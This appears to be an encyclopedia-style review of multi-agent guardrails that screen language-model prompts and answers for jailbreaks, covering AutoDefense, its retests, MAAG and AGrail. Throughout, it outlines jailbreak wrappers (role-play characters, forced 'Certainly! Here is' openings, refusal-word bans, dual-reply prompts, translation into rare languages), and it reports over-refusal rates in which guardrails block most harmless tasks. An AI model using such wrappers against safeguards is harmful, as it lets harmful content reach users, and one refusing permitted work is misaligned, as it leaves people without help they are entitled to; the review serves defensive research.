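# Fixed and adaptive coordination in multi-agent guardrails for language models

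## Jailbreaks, guardrails and the division of work among agents

A multi-agent guardrail is a group of language-model agents that share the work of checking what people ask a language model, or what it answers, and blocking harmful exchanges. Each agent is one or more calls to a language model, with its own instructions and task. Companies that build chatbots train the underlying models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons or with fraud, but people keep finding phrasings that get past this training. A guardrail adds a check outside the model.

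Researchers disagree about how to organise the agents in a multi-agent guardrail. In many designs, each agent keeps the same task and the same place in the order for every input, and some researchers blame this fixed arrangement when a guardrail fails against a new jailbreak. Others keep the arrangement but use better models, or update the guardrail between releases. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a new jailbreak, what counts as a change, and how experimenters count failures.

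### Requests and wrappers

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) sort the known attacks into six families in *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a survey since revised to cover work up to 2026. The families range from role-play prompts that people write to attacks in which one AI model writes the prompts used against another.

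Most jailbreaks contain a harmful request and a wrapper, the form that hides it. Suppose developers have trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The model refuses the request "Who is the murderer?" when a user types it plainly. The user might instead ask for a scene in which two librarians argue about the last chapter, or spell the question backwards and tell the model to decode and answer it. Only the wrapper has changed. A wrapper can also contain a harmless request, such as a scene in which the librarians argue about opening hours, so no one can tell from the wrapper alone what the user wants.

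Experimenters use the separation between wrapper and request to find out what a safety check responds to. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs prompts with byte-identical wrappers, one containing a harmful request and the other a harmless one. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) puts each request into four wrappers, including a historical case analysis, and puts a harmless counterpart in the same position. Wrapper and request can be hard to separate, as in leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits and so rewrites the request itself. Harmless counterparts are also hard to write, and at least one of those in *The Safety Relay* was still harmful.

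### Checking the question or the answer

*SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes a guardrail as a function that takes a piece of content and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user gets a stock refusal. An attack therefore succeeds only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model it protects produces harmful content.

A guardrail that checks inputs can block a harmful prompt before it reaches the protected model, which also saves computation. But the guardrail has to recognize the harmful request even when it is disguised. Wang and colleagues give the example of DrAttack, which hides the purpose of a harmful request by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces.

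A guardrail that checks answers has an easier task, because a harmful answer usually contains the harmful content in plain view even when the prompt disguised the request, although a user can also ask for an encoded answer. Checking answers adds delay, since the check cannot finish until the protected model has written something. Other guardrails read the model's internal activations while it processes the input, which requires access that outsiders do not have to a commercial model.

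A guardrail can check both the model's input and its answers. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) does this and reports detecting 93.1% of attacks at the input and 93.9% overall. If the overall figure counts attacks caught by either check, checking the answers raised the detection rate for those attacks by less than one percentage point.

A lone agent has to work out what the user wanted, apply a content policy and deliver a verdict in the right format, all from one long prompt. Small, cheap models follow long prompts badly and do better with shorter tasks, so *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has separate agents analyse the intention, infer the original prompt and make the final judgment. Splitting the work also lets the designer control what each agent sees, for instance by keeping the user's manipulative wording away from the agent that judges. However, Peng and colleagues list delay and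 coordination overhead as drawbacks of multi-agent defences. An early mistake can also mislead later agents, because a judge that receives "the user is writing a novel" from another agent starts from that description.

### Five parts that can change

A guardrail's coordination scheme consists of its agents' roles, the route an input takes through them, and the rules for who receives which message and who decides. Coordination is static when the scheme is the same for every input and does not change in use. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) criticises earlier multi-agent guardrails for their "static coordination schemes" and proposes a memory of past attacks as the remedy. But a guardrail can gain a memory without changing its coordination scheme, because its agents can keep the same jobs in the same order.

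| Part | What it is | What a change in use would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The task of each agent | The system adds a translator when it meets a new language |
| Route | Which agents handle an input, and in what order | The system starts sending doubtful inputs to an extra agent |
| Instructions | The text that each agent works from | The system rewrites the judge's prompt after a mistake |
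| Memory | Records of earlier inputs or failures that the guardrail consults later | An attack leaves a record, and later checks use it |
| Model weights | The numbers inside each model, which training sets | The system retrains an agent on last week's attacks |

A change in one part of a guardrail can affect another. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that keeps written rules in a memory and turns the rules that match an input into instructions for the model that answers it. The instructions change as the memory grows, but the roles, the usual order of work and the weights stay the same.

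A system can also treat inputs differently without learning. A router might send computer code to one checker and prose to another, and still follow the same rule a year later. Its coordination is not static, since the route depends on the input, but it has not adapted.

The word "static" can be misleading in this literature. Wang and colleagues classify a guardrail as static if it analyses inputs without altering them, and dynamic if it changes them, for example by paraphrasing. A guardrail that its owners retrained every night could still be static in that sense.

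### What makes a jailbreak new

Almost every paper in this field promises protection against novel attacks, and the word covers three situations of very different difficulty.

The mildest case is a new request in a known wrapper, such as the same two librarians arguing about another novel. A guardrail that recognises the librarians' scene has a good chance of catching this without further learning.

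Other attacks use wrappers that are new to the guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), an account of a guardrail in commercial use, describes six kinds of threat that got through it. Three were unfamiliar wrappers. One of these recast requests in classical Chinese, a register in which a request to synthesise an explosive and a harmless question about physical danger read almost the same. The other three were categories of harm that were new to the guardrail. These count as new requests, but they show that a new request is not always easy to catch, because recognising the wrapper is little help if nothing in the guardrail marks the content as harmful.

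The hardest case is an attack designed to beat this defence by someone who knows or has probed how it works. Hu and Hooi tested their own system against such an attack, which combines wrappers to avoid triggering the stored rules.

A result for one of these situations does not carry over to the others. In Hu and Hooi's main experiment, the memory starts empty and prompts from one attack family arrive in sequence. The wrapper is unfamiliar only until the system stores a rule for it, so the rest of the run tests the system on new requests in a known wrapper.

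### Counting failures

Three rates recur in the experiments:

- Attack success rate (ASR) = attacks that end in a harmful answer reaching the user ÷ all attacks
- False positive rate (FPR) = harmless exchanges that the guardrail blocks ÷ all harmless exchanges
- Over-refusal rate = harmless requests that look harmful and meet a refusal ÷ all harmless requests that look harmful

If 16 of 200 attacks on a guardrail succeed, its ASR is 16 ÷ 200, or 8%. If the guardrail also blocks 70 of 1,000 harmless requests, its FPR is 70 ÷ 1,000, or 7%.

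The over-refusal rate is calculated in the same way as the FPR, but on harmless prompts that look harmful. For example, a crude filter may block "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill". A guardrail can do well on requests about recipes and homework and still do badly on questions like this. *Membrane* (2026), which presents a memory-based guardrail, reports refusal rates for the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a test set for AI agents that use tools. The new guardrail refused 7–14% of them, compared with 28–53% for other memory-based guardrails and 73–85% for static guards. These figures come from the new system's developers, and even the lowest rate is a considerable burden on honest users.

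The attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the guardrail and the model it protects, so a low rate may be due more to the model than to the guardrail. In Hu and Hooi's tests, CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests by encryption, succeeded 57.0% of the time against the undefended model Qwen2.5-7B and 5.1% of the time against Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. With the Gemini model, there are few successful attacks left for a guardrail to prevent. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a pass-guardrail rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, regardless of how the model responds.

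The number of blocked exchanges that were harmless depends on how much of the traffic is harmful, so an operator cannot work it out from the ASR and FPR alone. Suppose the guardrail in the example handles 10,000 exchanges and, generously, that it blocks all of the 92% of attacks that fail. The harmful shares below are illustrative assumptions.

| Harmful share of traffic | Attacks blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
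|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,600 | 350 | 7% |
| 10% | 920 | 630 | 41% |
| 1% | 92 | 693 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 699 | 99% |

The guardrail is equally accurate in every row, but if one exchange in a hundred is an attack, nearly nine in ten of the exchanges it blocks are harmless. A 7% FPR can therefore look acceptable on a test set that is half attacks and still be too high for a product.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many attempts count as one attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that experimenters often allow several attempts per request and count the attack as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for ninety. In their own test, they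 put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to the small model Llama 2-7B once each, and none succeeded. When they repeated each request 100 times, a model that scored the answers classified at least one as a success for half of the requests.

### Deciding that an attack succeeded

There are two common methods for deciding whether an answer was harmful. The first, which takes little compute, searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot assist" and counts the attack as a success if none appears. The second uses another language model to judge the answer.

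Hu and Hooi report the attack success rate (ASR) measured both by refusal phrases and by a judge model. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer from 1 to 10, and a rating of 7 or more counts as a successful attack. For ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a request and nests it in another task, the ASR against undefended Qwen2.5-7B was 97.0% by refusal phrases and 27.0% by the judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found a still wider gap when they translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tried them on three small open models. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases if every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% according to a judge built on the model Qwen3-30B. They attribute the gap to answers that contain no refusal but also give no help. In 31 of the 50 final answers they reviewed from one model, the model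 had merely translated the request back into English.

Phrase lists can also count harmful answers as refusals. The list that Hu and Hooi use includes "illegal", "creativity" and "awesome coffee", so a fully harmful answer that mentioned creativity would count as a refusal. They treat the judge's figure as the main one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a comparison of defences, dropped phrase matching after frequent misjudgments in pilot runs.

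Model judges are better, but they also disagree with one another. For DeepInception, which wraps requests in layers of fiction, a classifier that Nguyen and colleagues tried counted 0 successes out of 150, while their Qwen3 judge counted 56. They note that the disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. Human labels are needed to determine that.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automated judges with human judgments. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of one set of answers and 95.2% of another. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test suite, gives a single overall verdict. On the second set, which leaves out plain refusals and so keeps the harder cases, people confirmed only 64.7% of the attacks it counted as successful. Overcounting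 successes inflates the ASR and makes a guardrail look worse than it is. Mu's ranking also calls for some caution, because the team that built JADES built the first set.

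## The case for fixed roles: AutoDefense and its retests

AutoDefense, Zeng and colleagues' 2024 guardrail, gives the same agents the same tasks in the same order for every answer it checks. Hu and Hooi use it as the multi-agent baseline for their own system, and a 2025 study reran it on additional attacks. Its design shows why someone might want fixed roles, and its results show how much of the protection comes from those roles rather than from the models that fill them.

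### Reasons to fix the roles

Each agent in AutoDefense gets instructions for only its own step, with one worked example, so a small open model can follow them and guard a larger commercial one. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoDefense among the defences that need no training and no access to the protected model's internals. An operator can therefore move it from one model to another without rebuilding it.

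A fixed chain also makes wrong verdicts easier to investigate. Each agent writes out its analysis before the next one starts, so an investigator can see whether the first analysis was bad or the judge ignored a good one. *X-Guard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guardrail with separate modules for language detection, translation and safety evaluation, criticizes single-pass guardrails for not showing how they reach a decision. Written reasoning gives an investigator somewhere to start, although it is not always the real cause of a language model's verdict.

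AutoDefense's agents also read only the protected model's answer, so they don't see the wrapper. Zeng and colleagues therefore expect the type of attack to make little difference.

Related work offers some support for fixed roles. *DialogGuard* (2025), a paper on judging sensitive answers, cites a dialogue moderation system that splits the work into summarising, categorising, estimating severity and checking policy, and gives more consistent results than a single agent. The paper adds that researchers know less about generic arrangements such as debates and majority votes.

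### From answer to verdict

Zeng and colleagues explain the system with a stop sign. GPT-3.5 refused to say which tools a person needs to cut one down, but gave a list when the user told it to begin with "Certainly! Here is". If AutoDefense received that list, it would handle it as follows:

1. The input agent puts the answer into a template with a content policy based on OpenAI's usage rules. The policy requires users to obey the law, not to harm themselves or others with the service, and not to use its output to harm others.
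2. The coordinator calls on the intention analyser, which describes what the text is for and what it implies. Its instructions ask for a fair argument and no verdict.
3. The coordinator calls on the prompt analyser, which guesses three requests that could have produced the text. In the worked example, one guess comes from someone who wants to dismantle a metal sign for an art project.
4. The coordinator calls on the judge and supplies the answer and the policy again. The judge reads the two analyses and writes "VALID" or "INVALID", with a reason.
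5. The output agent passes on the original answer or replaces it with a fixed refusal.

The guessing step tries to recover the request, without its wrapper, from the answer. This is often possible because a wrapper consists mostly of instructions about how to answer, while the content of the answer comes from the request inside it. Zeng and colleagues hope that the plain request will trigger the refusal training of the model reading it, which is the training that the wrapper defeated in the protected model.

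The coordinator calls on the agents in a fixed order, reminding each one of its role and telling it which words to begin with. The coordinator cannot skip an agent, add one or go back in response to an answer.

Zeng and colleagues also built two smaller versions. One gives both analyses to a single agent and keeps a separate judge. The other uses only one agent, whose prompt contains all three steps and requires it to reason through them in order before giving a verdict.

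### The 2024 results

For the main test, Zeng and colleagues put 390 harmful questions from 13 categories to GPT-3.5. To get around refusals, they wrapped each question in instructions that banned words common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "however", and required the answer to begin with "Certainly! Here is". They collected five answers to each question, 1,950 in all. To measure false positives, they used 1,000 pairs of requests and answers from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They had written and tuned the agents' prompts on a small, separate set of questions and fixed all settings before the main test.

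Without a guardrail, the ASR was 55.74%. A single agent running on LLaMA-2-13b, a small open model from Meta, cut it to 9.44%, and three agents on the same model cut it to 7.95%. The number of harmful answers that reached the user fell from about 1,087 to 184 with one agent and to 155 with three.

Most of the improvement therefore came with the first agent. Xu and colleagues rate a defence by the share of successful attacks it removes, (α − α_d) ÷ α, where α is the ASR without the defence and α_d is the ASR with it. By this measure, the single agent removed 83% and the three agents removed 86%.

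Other defences did much worse on the same attacks. The ASR was 21.28% with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and 53.79% with OpenAI's moderation service. The most useful comparison is with Self Defense, which also asks a single model whether an answer is harmful. Its ASR was 43.64%, against 9.44% for AutoDefense with a single agent. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the step-by-step analysis in their prompt. If they are right, breaking the task into steps reduced the ASR far more than assigning those steps to separate agents.

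A later result fits this reading. In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Intention Analysis, a defence that applies the idea behind AutoDefense's first step to the user's prompt. It lowered the average ASR across nine attacks from 34.00% to 4.22%, without a chain of specialised agents. The two experiments used different models and questions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

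Two features of the 2024 test favor the guardrail or make the result harder to interpret. First, the harmless requests were easy; one asked for feedback on an employee's performance. The three agents still blocked 6.76% of the answers, and the test did not measure over-refusal. Second, the test's meaning of "harmful" is open to dispute. To show the benefit of three agents, Zeng and colleagues print an answer that names five large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, as shares to consider buying. The single agent approved it, but the three agents blocked it as unlicensed investment advice. The paper counts this as a success, though many users would count it as a false positive.

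### Do the roles or the models do the work?

Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with nine different models running the agents. GPT-3.5 remained the protected model throughout.

| Model running the agents | ASR, one agent | ASR, three agents | FPR, one agent | FPR, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
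| LLaMA-2-13b | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
| Mistral-7b | 12.31% | 22.82% | 3.98% | 0.60% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 11.59% | 12.77% | 2.22% | 0.44% |
| Vicuna-7b | 13.33% | 22.31% | 37.84% | 2.40% |
| Vicuna-13b | 26.00% | 26.15% | 2.88% | 0.38% |
| Vicuna-33b | 28.31% | 23.59% | 2.40% | 1.64% |

Going from one agent to three lowered both error rates for only two models, Vicuna-33b and LLaMA-2-13b, which the paper uses for its main result. With the other seven models, one error rate fell and the other rose. GPT-3.5, Mistral-7b, Mixtral and the two smaller Vicuna models became more lenient, while LLaMA-2-7b and LLaMA-2-70b became stricter.

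The trade can still be worthwhile. With Vicuna-7b, the lone agent blocked more than a third of everyday answers, which would make a product unusable, while the three agents blocked 2.40%. But a designer can also make a lone agent stricter or more lenient by rewording its instructions. The 2024 test does not compare one and three agents at the same FPR, which would be necessary to show that separate roles improve the agents' judgment.

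The choice of model affected the ASR more than splitting the work among agents did. With three agents, the ASR ranged from 3.13% to 26.15% across models, while splitting the work changed each model's ASR by no more than about 10.5 points. Zeng and colleagues accept that the guardrail depends on the safety training of its models, and recommend the LLaMA-2 family for that reason.

One of their examples shows how the verdict can depend on the model used, even when the roles and their order stay the same. The protected model had written jokes about a wheelchair user. With Vicuna-13b in all three roles, the intention analyser classified the jokes as light-hearted, the prompt analyser inferred a request for clean and harmless humour, and the judge approved the answer. With LLaMA-2-13b, the intention analyser flagged the jokes as possibly ableist, the prompt analyser inferred a request for jokes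 about disability, and the judge blocked the answer.

In another example, a LLaMA-2-13b agent was asked to analyse an answer about forging identity documents, but it apologised and refused to discuss the subject. Although the agent failed at its role, the judge still correctly blocked the answer. An analyser that refused as readily on harmless answers would make the judge more likely to block those too. This may explain part of the 37.32% FPR with LLaMA-2-7b, but the paper does not examine the possibility.

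However, a model that is easy to jailbreak can still be a good guard. The wrapper jailbroke GPT-3.5 more than half the time when GPT-3.5 was the protected model, yet GPT-3.5 had the lowest ASR of all nine models when used as a single-agent guard. As a guard, it did not receive the wrapper. This is good evidence for checking answers separately, even with a single agent.

### Why more agents need not catch more attacks

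In some arrangements, three agents catch more harmful answers than one. Suppose three checkers work independently, each missing 10% of harmful answers and wrongly blocking 5% of harmless ones, and any of them can block an answer. A harmful answer gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But together they also block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of harmless answers.

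In AutoDefense, however, only the judge can block an answer, and the other agents supply it with text that can help or mislead it. Adding agents can therefore raise or lower the ASR, as it did in the 2024 test.

Adding an agent with a different kind of training had a clearer effect. To lower the FPR of the LLaMA-2-7b version, Zeng and colleagues added Llama Guard as a fourth agent. Llama Guard works best with both the request and the answer, but AutoDefense hides the request. They therefore paired the answer with each of the prompt analyser's guesses at the request and had Llama Guard classify the pairs. If it classified no pair as unsafe, it reported to the judge that the answer was safe.

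The FPR fell from 37.32% to 6.80%, while the ASR rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. Compared with the lone LLaMA-2-7b agent, the four agents let through about as many attacks and blocked far fewer harmless answers, 6.80% against 17.16%. The prompt analyser's role was clearly useful here, because it supplied something that the classifier needed. Changing the model worked even better. Three agents running on LLaMA-2-13b, without the fourth agent, had almost the same FPR, 6.76%, and a lower ASR, 7.95%.

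Results on other protected models also give little reason to add agents. Zeng and colleagues attacked Vicuna-13b with AIM, a role-play wrapper that succeeded 64.87% of the time without a guardrail. The ASR was 5.23% with one agent, 5.49% with two and 5.38% with three. On Mixtral, it was 10.31% with one agent and 9.84% with three. For both models, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The three-agent results varied less from run to run, however, which is useful to an operator who has to promise a level of protection.

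Extra agents slow the check. On an Nvidia H100, a fast data-centre chip, an average check took 2.81 seconds with one agent, 5.53 with two and 6.95 with three. Zeng and colleagues argue that the lone agent is faster partly because it skips steps in its reasoning, and that a thorough lone agent would write about as much text as three. Users wait even when their requests are harmless, because the guardrail has to read every answer. Mia and colleagues also point out that a check on the finished answer cannot undo what an AI agent has already done with its tools.

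### The 2025 retest

Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, aimed to retest AutoDefense with newer models and more attacks, but the models changed less than the attacks did. GPT-3.5 still wrote the answers and ran the one-agent check, while the newer GPT-4.1 only graded the results.

They collected 390 answers for each of three wrappers: the original from the 2024 test, BetterDan and JB. BetterDan tells the model to play a character with no limits. JB tells it to answer twice, first as ordinary ChatGPT and then as a captive chatbot that can earn its freedom by obeying. Without a guardrail, the ASR was 48.72% for the original wrapper, 29.74% for BetterDan and 55.13% for JB.

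Wit and Pang call a harmless answer "positive", so their false positives are harmful answers that the guardrail approved. With their counts converted to ASR and FPR, the results are as follows:

| Wrapper | Agents | Harmful answers let through | ASR | Harmless answers blocked | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 | 1.3% | 27 of 200 | 13.5% |
| Original | 2 | 36 of 190 | 9.2% | 7 of 200 | 3.5% |
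| Original | 3 | 41 of 190 | 10.5% | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 | 1.3% | 200 of 274 | 73.0% |
| BetterDan | 2 | 29 of 116 | 7.4% | 26 of 274 | 9.5% |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 of 116 | 7.9% | 3 of 274 | 1.1% |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 1.5% | 110 of 175 | 62.9% |
| JB | 2 | 82 of 215 | 21.0% | 40 of 175 | 22.9% |
| JB | 3 | 139 of 215 | 35.6% | 19 of 175 | 10.9% |

With every wrapper, systems with more agents let through more harmful answers and blocked fewer harmless ones. GPT-3.5 showed the same trend in the 2024 test. The worst case was JB, where three agents approved 139 of 215 harmful answers, nearly two thirds.

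The paper's text sometimes contradicts these figures. In the abstract, Wit and Pang write that multi-agent systems resist jailbreaks better, "especially by reducing false negatives", but they use "false negative" to mean a harmless answer that the guardrail blocked. They also write that precision, the share of approved answers that were harmless, rises with the number of agents. In their results it falls for all three wrappers, including from 0.92 to 0.53 for JB.

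The comparison between one agent and several is also less controlled than in the 2024 test. The single agent's prompt, as Wit and Pang print it, contains neither the step-by-step analysis nor the three policy rules that the judge receives in the larger versions. It also requires the verdict before the explanation. Going from one agent to two therefore changes the instructions as well as the number of agents. Going from two to three is a fairer test because it only divides the analyser's work between two agents. This raised the ASR by half a point for BetterDan, about one point for the original wrapper and almost 15 points for JB.

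The FPR in the retest measures something different from the FPR in the 2024 test. All the retest's answers came from attacks, so the "harmless" ones are cases where the jailbreak failed. Some of them are refusals, and the user loses nothing when a guardrail replaces one refusal with another. The lone agent's high FPR for BetterDan, 73.0%, is therefore weak evidence of how often it would block a recipe or a homework answer. Wit and Pang present their figures alongside AutoDefense's FPR, which was measured on everyday requests.

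### How a wrapper reaches the judge

The JB results weaken the argument that checking only answers keeps the jailbreak away from the agents. JB's instructions lead the protected model to write a polite refusal followed by a second reply that complies, so the attacker can influence agents that never see the user's prompt. In one case, the model first declined to help plan a prison escape and then, as JB, offered to help. The two-agent version approved the answer because of the refusal.

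Wit and Pang suggest that splitting the task can make the agents lose sight of the whole. They do not test this, but some of the agents' explanations are consistent with it. One answer listed programming languages that people use to write malware. The judge in the three-agent version approved the answer, relying on the intention analyser's description of it as factual and educational. An analyser told to be fair and avoid judgment may well describe an answer this way.

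The same example raises a doubt about the grading. GPT-4.1 counted the answer as harmful, although it named common languages such as C++ and Python, which anyone can look up. It also counted the prison answer as harmful, although that answer offered help without giving any. Wit and Pang think it was wrong to count an answer that listed pornographic websites as harmless. They read some of the disputed answers but did not label the whole set by hand. Some of JB's 139 successes may therefore be grading errors, and the true ASR could be lower.

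### What follows for a fixed arrangement

Wit and Pang conclude that no single number of agents is best for every attack. They rank the versions by the F1 score and by P4, a score that stays the same whichever class the experimenter calls positive:

P4 = 4 × TP × TN ÷ [4 × TP × TN + (TP + TN) × (FP + FN)]

TP and TN are the correctly classified answers of each class, and FP and FN are the errors. On both scores, three agents did best against BetterDan, two agents against JB, and one agent against the original wrapper. Wit and Pang infer that a fixed set-up will be hard to use in a real product, which must handle all kinds of input, and suggest that future systems could choose their agents adaptively.

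The inference depends heavily on the scores. P4 treats a blocked harmless answer as seriously as an approved harmful one, although Wit and Pang call the approved harmful answer the graver error. A single agent does best against all three wrappers if an operator cares only about stopping harmful answers, and three agents do best if the operator cares only about leaving harmless answers alone. The best number of agents varies between wrappers only for an operator who weighs the two errors against each other, and the weights should come from real traffic, which the retest did not include.

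Zeng and colleagues had already named the fixed order in which AutoDefense's agents communicate as a limitation in an appendix. They suggest that a coordinator able to choose the next agent during the analysis could solve problems better, but they report no experiment with a flexible order. They also list as limitations that they tried only one division of roles and added only one outside defence.

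Mia and colleagues make the criticism more firmly, describing AutoDefense as "constrained by its fixed communication structure". However, they are discussing how to protect the messages agents send one another, and also note that AutoDefense does not verify who sent a message, which is a separate problem from failing to recognise a new jailbreak.

An adaptive coordinator would also need a way to determine which arrangement suits each answer. This is fairly easy with the JB wrapper, because its answers contain two labelled replies, and a simple rule could send each one to the judge separately. But an answer to the original wrapper may contain nothing unusual except the word "Certainly", and a guardrail that doesn't receive the prompt would have little else to base the choice on.

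## The argument that fixed coordination cannot meet new attacks

Wit and Pang only suggest that future guardrails might choose their agents adaptively. In December 2025, when Leng and colleagues presented their own system, the Multi-Agent Adaptive Guard (MAAG), they argued that multi-agent guardrails fail against new jailbreaks because they use "static coordination schemes". They cite AGrail, AgentSafe and AegisLLM, but not AutoDefense, the clearest case of a fixed arrangement.

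They make this argument in one sentence of their review of earlier work and do not explain how static coordination leads to failure. Most of what they write about new attacks concerns single classifiers, which learn from a fixed dataset and are expensive to retrain whenever attackers find a new wrapper.

*Adversarial-Test-Driven Multi-Agent LLM Defense* (2026), a paper in the journal *Electronics*, calls existing multi-agent guardrails static because people write the agents' roles and prompts by hand and then don't update them, while attackers keep changing their methods. Its main example is AutoDefense. Hu and Hooi instead object that AutoDefense and AegisLLM treat each interaction separately, so a successful attack leaves them no better prepared for later ones.

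### Three complaints

The argument combines three complaints, and a guardrail can be open to one without being open to the others.

One complaint is that the guardrail applies the same questions to every input. AutoDefense's agents always analyze what an answer is for and which requests could have produced it, whether the answer is a poem or a computer program. The complaint is about the agents' instructions, or about the roles and route if no agent is assigned the right question. It is plausible when a wrapper requires a particular question, such as whether a string of letters is a code. But a general question can also cover wrappers nobody foresaw. "Would this answer help someone forge a passport?" works whether the user hid the request in a story or in classical Chinese, provided the model can answer it.

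Another complaint is that an early agent's mistake passes down the chain. In *Adversarial-Test-Driven Multi-Agent LLM Defense*, which uses AutoDefense's three roles, the intention analyser sends its description to both the prompt analyser and the judge, so a bad description can mislead both. This problem comes from the rules for who receives which message, and a flexible order would not necessarily fix it. A guardrail that chose a new order for every input could still have a judge that relied on a bad description. A fixed arrangement can also include an agent whose job is to correct the one before it.

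None of the three papers measures how often early mistakes mislead the judge. Counting the mistakes would not show this, because the judge also sees the answer and may ignore a bad description. Suppose the intention analyser misdescribes 10% of harmful answers, and the judge approves 60% of those but only 5% of the ones described correctly. The guardrail then lets through 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5% of harmful answers. If an experimenter replaced every bad description with a good one and the figure fell to 5%, the chain's early mistakes would account for the other 5.5 points.

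The remaining complaint, that the guardrail learns nothing from a failure, has the best evidence behind it. This is mainly a complaint about memory, although an operator could also respond to failures by rewriting the instructions or retraining the models. When Hu and Hooi froze their own system's memory, so that a successful attack no longer produced a new rule, the same kind of attack kept succeeding. Both versions performed the same steps in the same order until the learning step, so the experiment is evidence for memory, not for flexible coordination.

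The remedies these researchers propose also leave coordination largely unchanged. *Adversarial-Test-Driven Multi-Agent LLM Defense* keeps the three roles and rewrites their prompts. MAAG adds a memory of past inputs, but every input goes through the same stages in the same order. Hu and Hooi regard the memory as their contribution and the division into agents as merely a way to implement it. Taken literally, "static coordination" describes MAAG about as well as it describes the systems that Leng and colleagues criticise.

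### AGrail's changing checklist

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail for AI agents that operate a computer or a web browser. The guardrail examines each action before it takes effect, using three general criteria (the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information) and any rules an operator adds for a particular task. Two copies of the same language model act as the Analyzer and the Executor, and they share a memory of safety checks.

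Suppose an AI agent is about to move a file into a folder that may already contain a file with the same name. AGrail works as follows:

1. A smaller model restates the action in general terms, both in plain language and as a command. AGrail uses the two versions together to search its memory for similar actions.
2. The Analyzer reads the checks stored for those actions. It can revise them, merge duplicates or add new ones, such as whether the move would overwrite anything.
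3. The Executor goes through the list. It can delete a check that is wrong, redundant or likely to block legitimate work. It answers the others by its own reasoning or by calling a tool, which in this case looks inside the folder.
4. AGrail allows or blocks the action, and stores the revised list for the next similar one.

AGrail's roles, their order and the model weights stay the same, but it learns in use by changing its memory. The memory holds the Executor's questions, so these aren't the same for every input. The Executor can also delete the Analyzer's bad checks, which partly protects AGrail against errors that pass down the chain. If the Analyzer overlooks a check, the error is harder to repair because the Executor works from the Analyzer's list.

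*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a paper on guardrails that learn from users' reports, includes AGrail among guardrails whose definition of harm is static, but also credits it with "an updatable safety checklist". Both descriptions can be right, since the general criteria stay fixed while the checks under them change. The paper's more serious criticism is that a checklist is too coarse when similar cases need opposite verdicts. For example, it may be fine to mention that a friend went to a public talk, but not that the friend went to a fringe event.

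Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates learning from coordination. They used Mind2Web-SC, a test of whether a guardrail can enforce safety rules on a web agent, to compare three versions of AGrail that all had the same two roles. One had no memory, one had a memory that was filled on training tasks and then frozen, and one kept learning during the test. The scores are out of 100.

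| Model | Test tasks | No memory | Frozen memory | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same domains as training | 95.6 | 96.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Same domains as training | 67.9 | 70.9 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | New domains | 89.7 | 93.9 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | New domains | 65.9 | 68.0 | 77.8 |

Learning in use gave the best score in every row of the table, so fixed roles did not prevent AGrail from adapting. The gains were larger for GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, but also less certain. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the order of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy averaged only 72.8%, give or take 8.3 points, so some of its gain in the table may come from a lucky order. The choice of model mattered more than memory, since Claude with no memory beat GPT-4o-mini with continual learning by more than 11 points in both settings. In AutoDefense, the choice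 of model also mattered more than the number of agents.

The tests also suggest that a guardrail gains little by working out its own questions when the designer already knows the rules. On EICU-AC, which tests who may see intensive-care patients' records, AGrail's best accuracy was 98.4%, while GuardAgent, a multi-agent guardrail that relies on rules people specify in advance, reached 98.7%. On Mind2Web-SC, a single GPT-4o with one worked example scored 99.0%, compared with 98.4% for AGrail on the same model.

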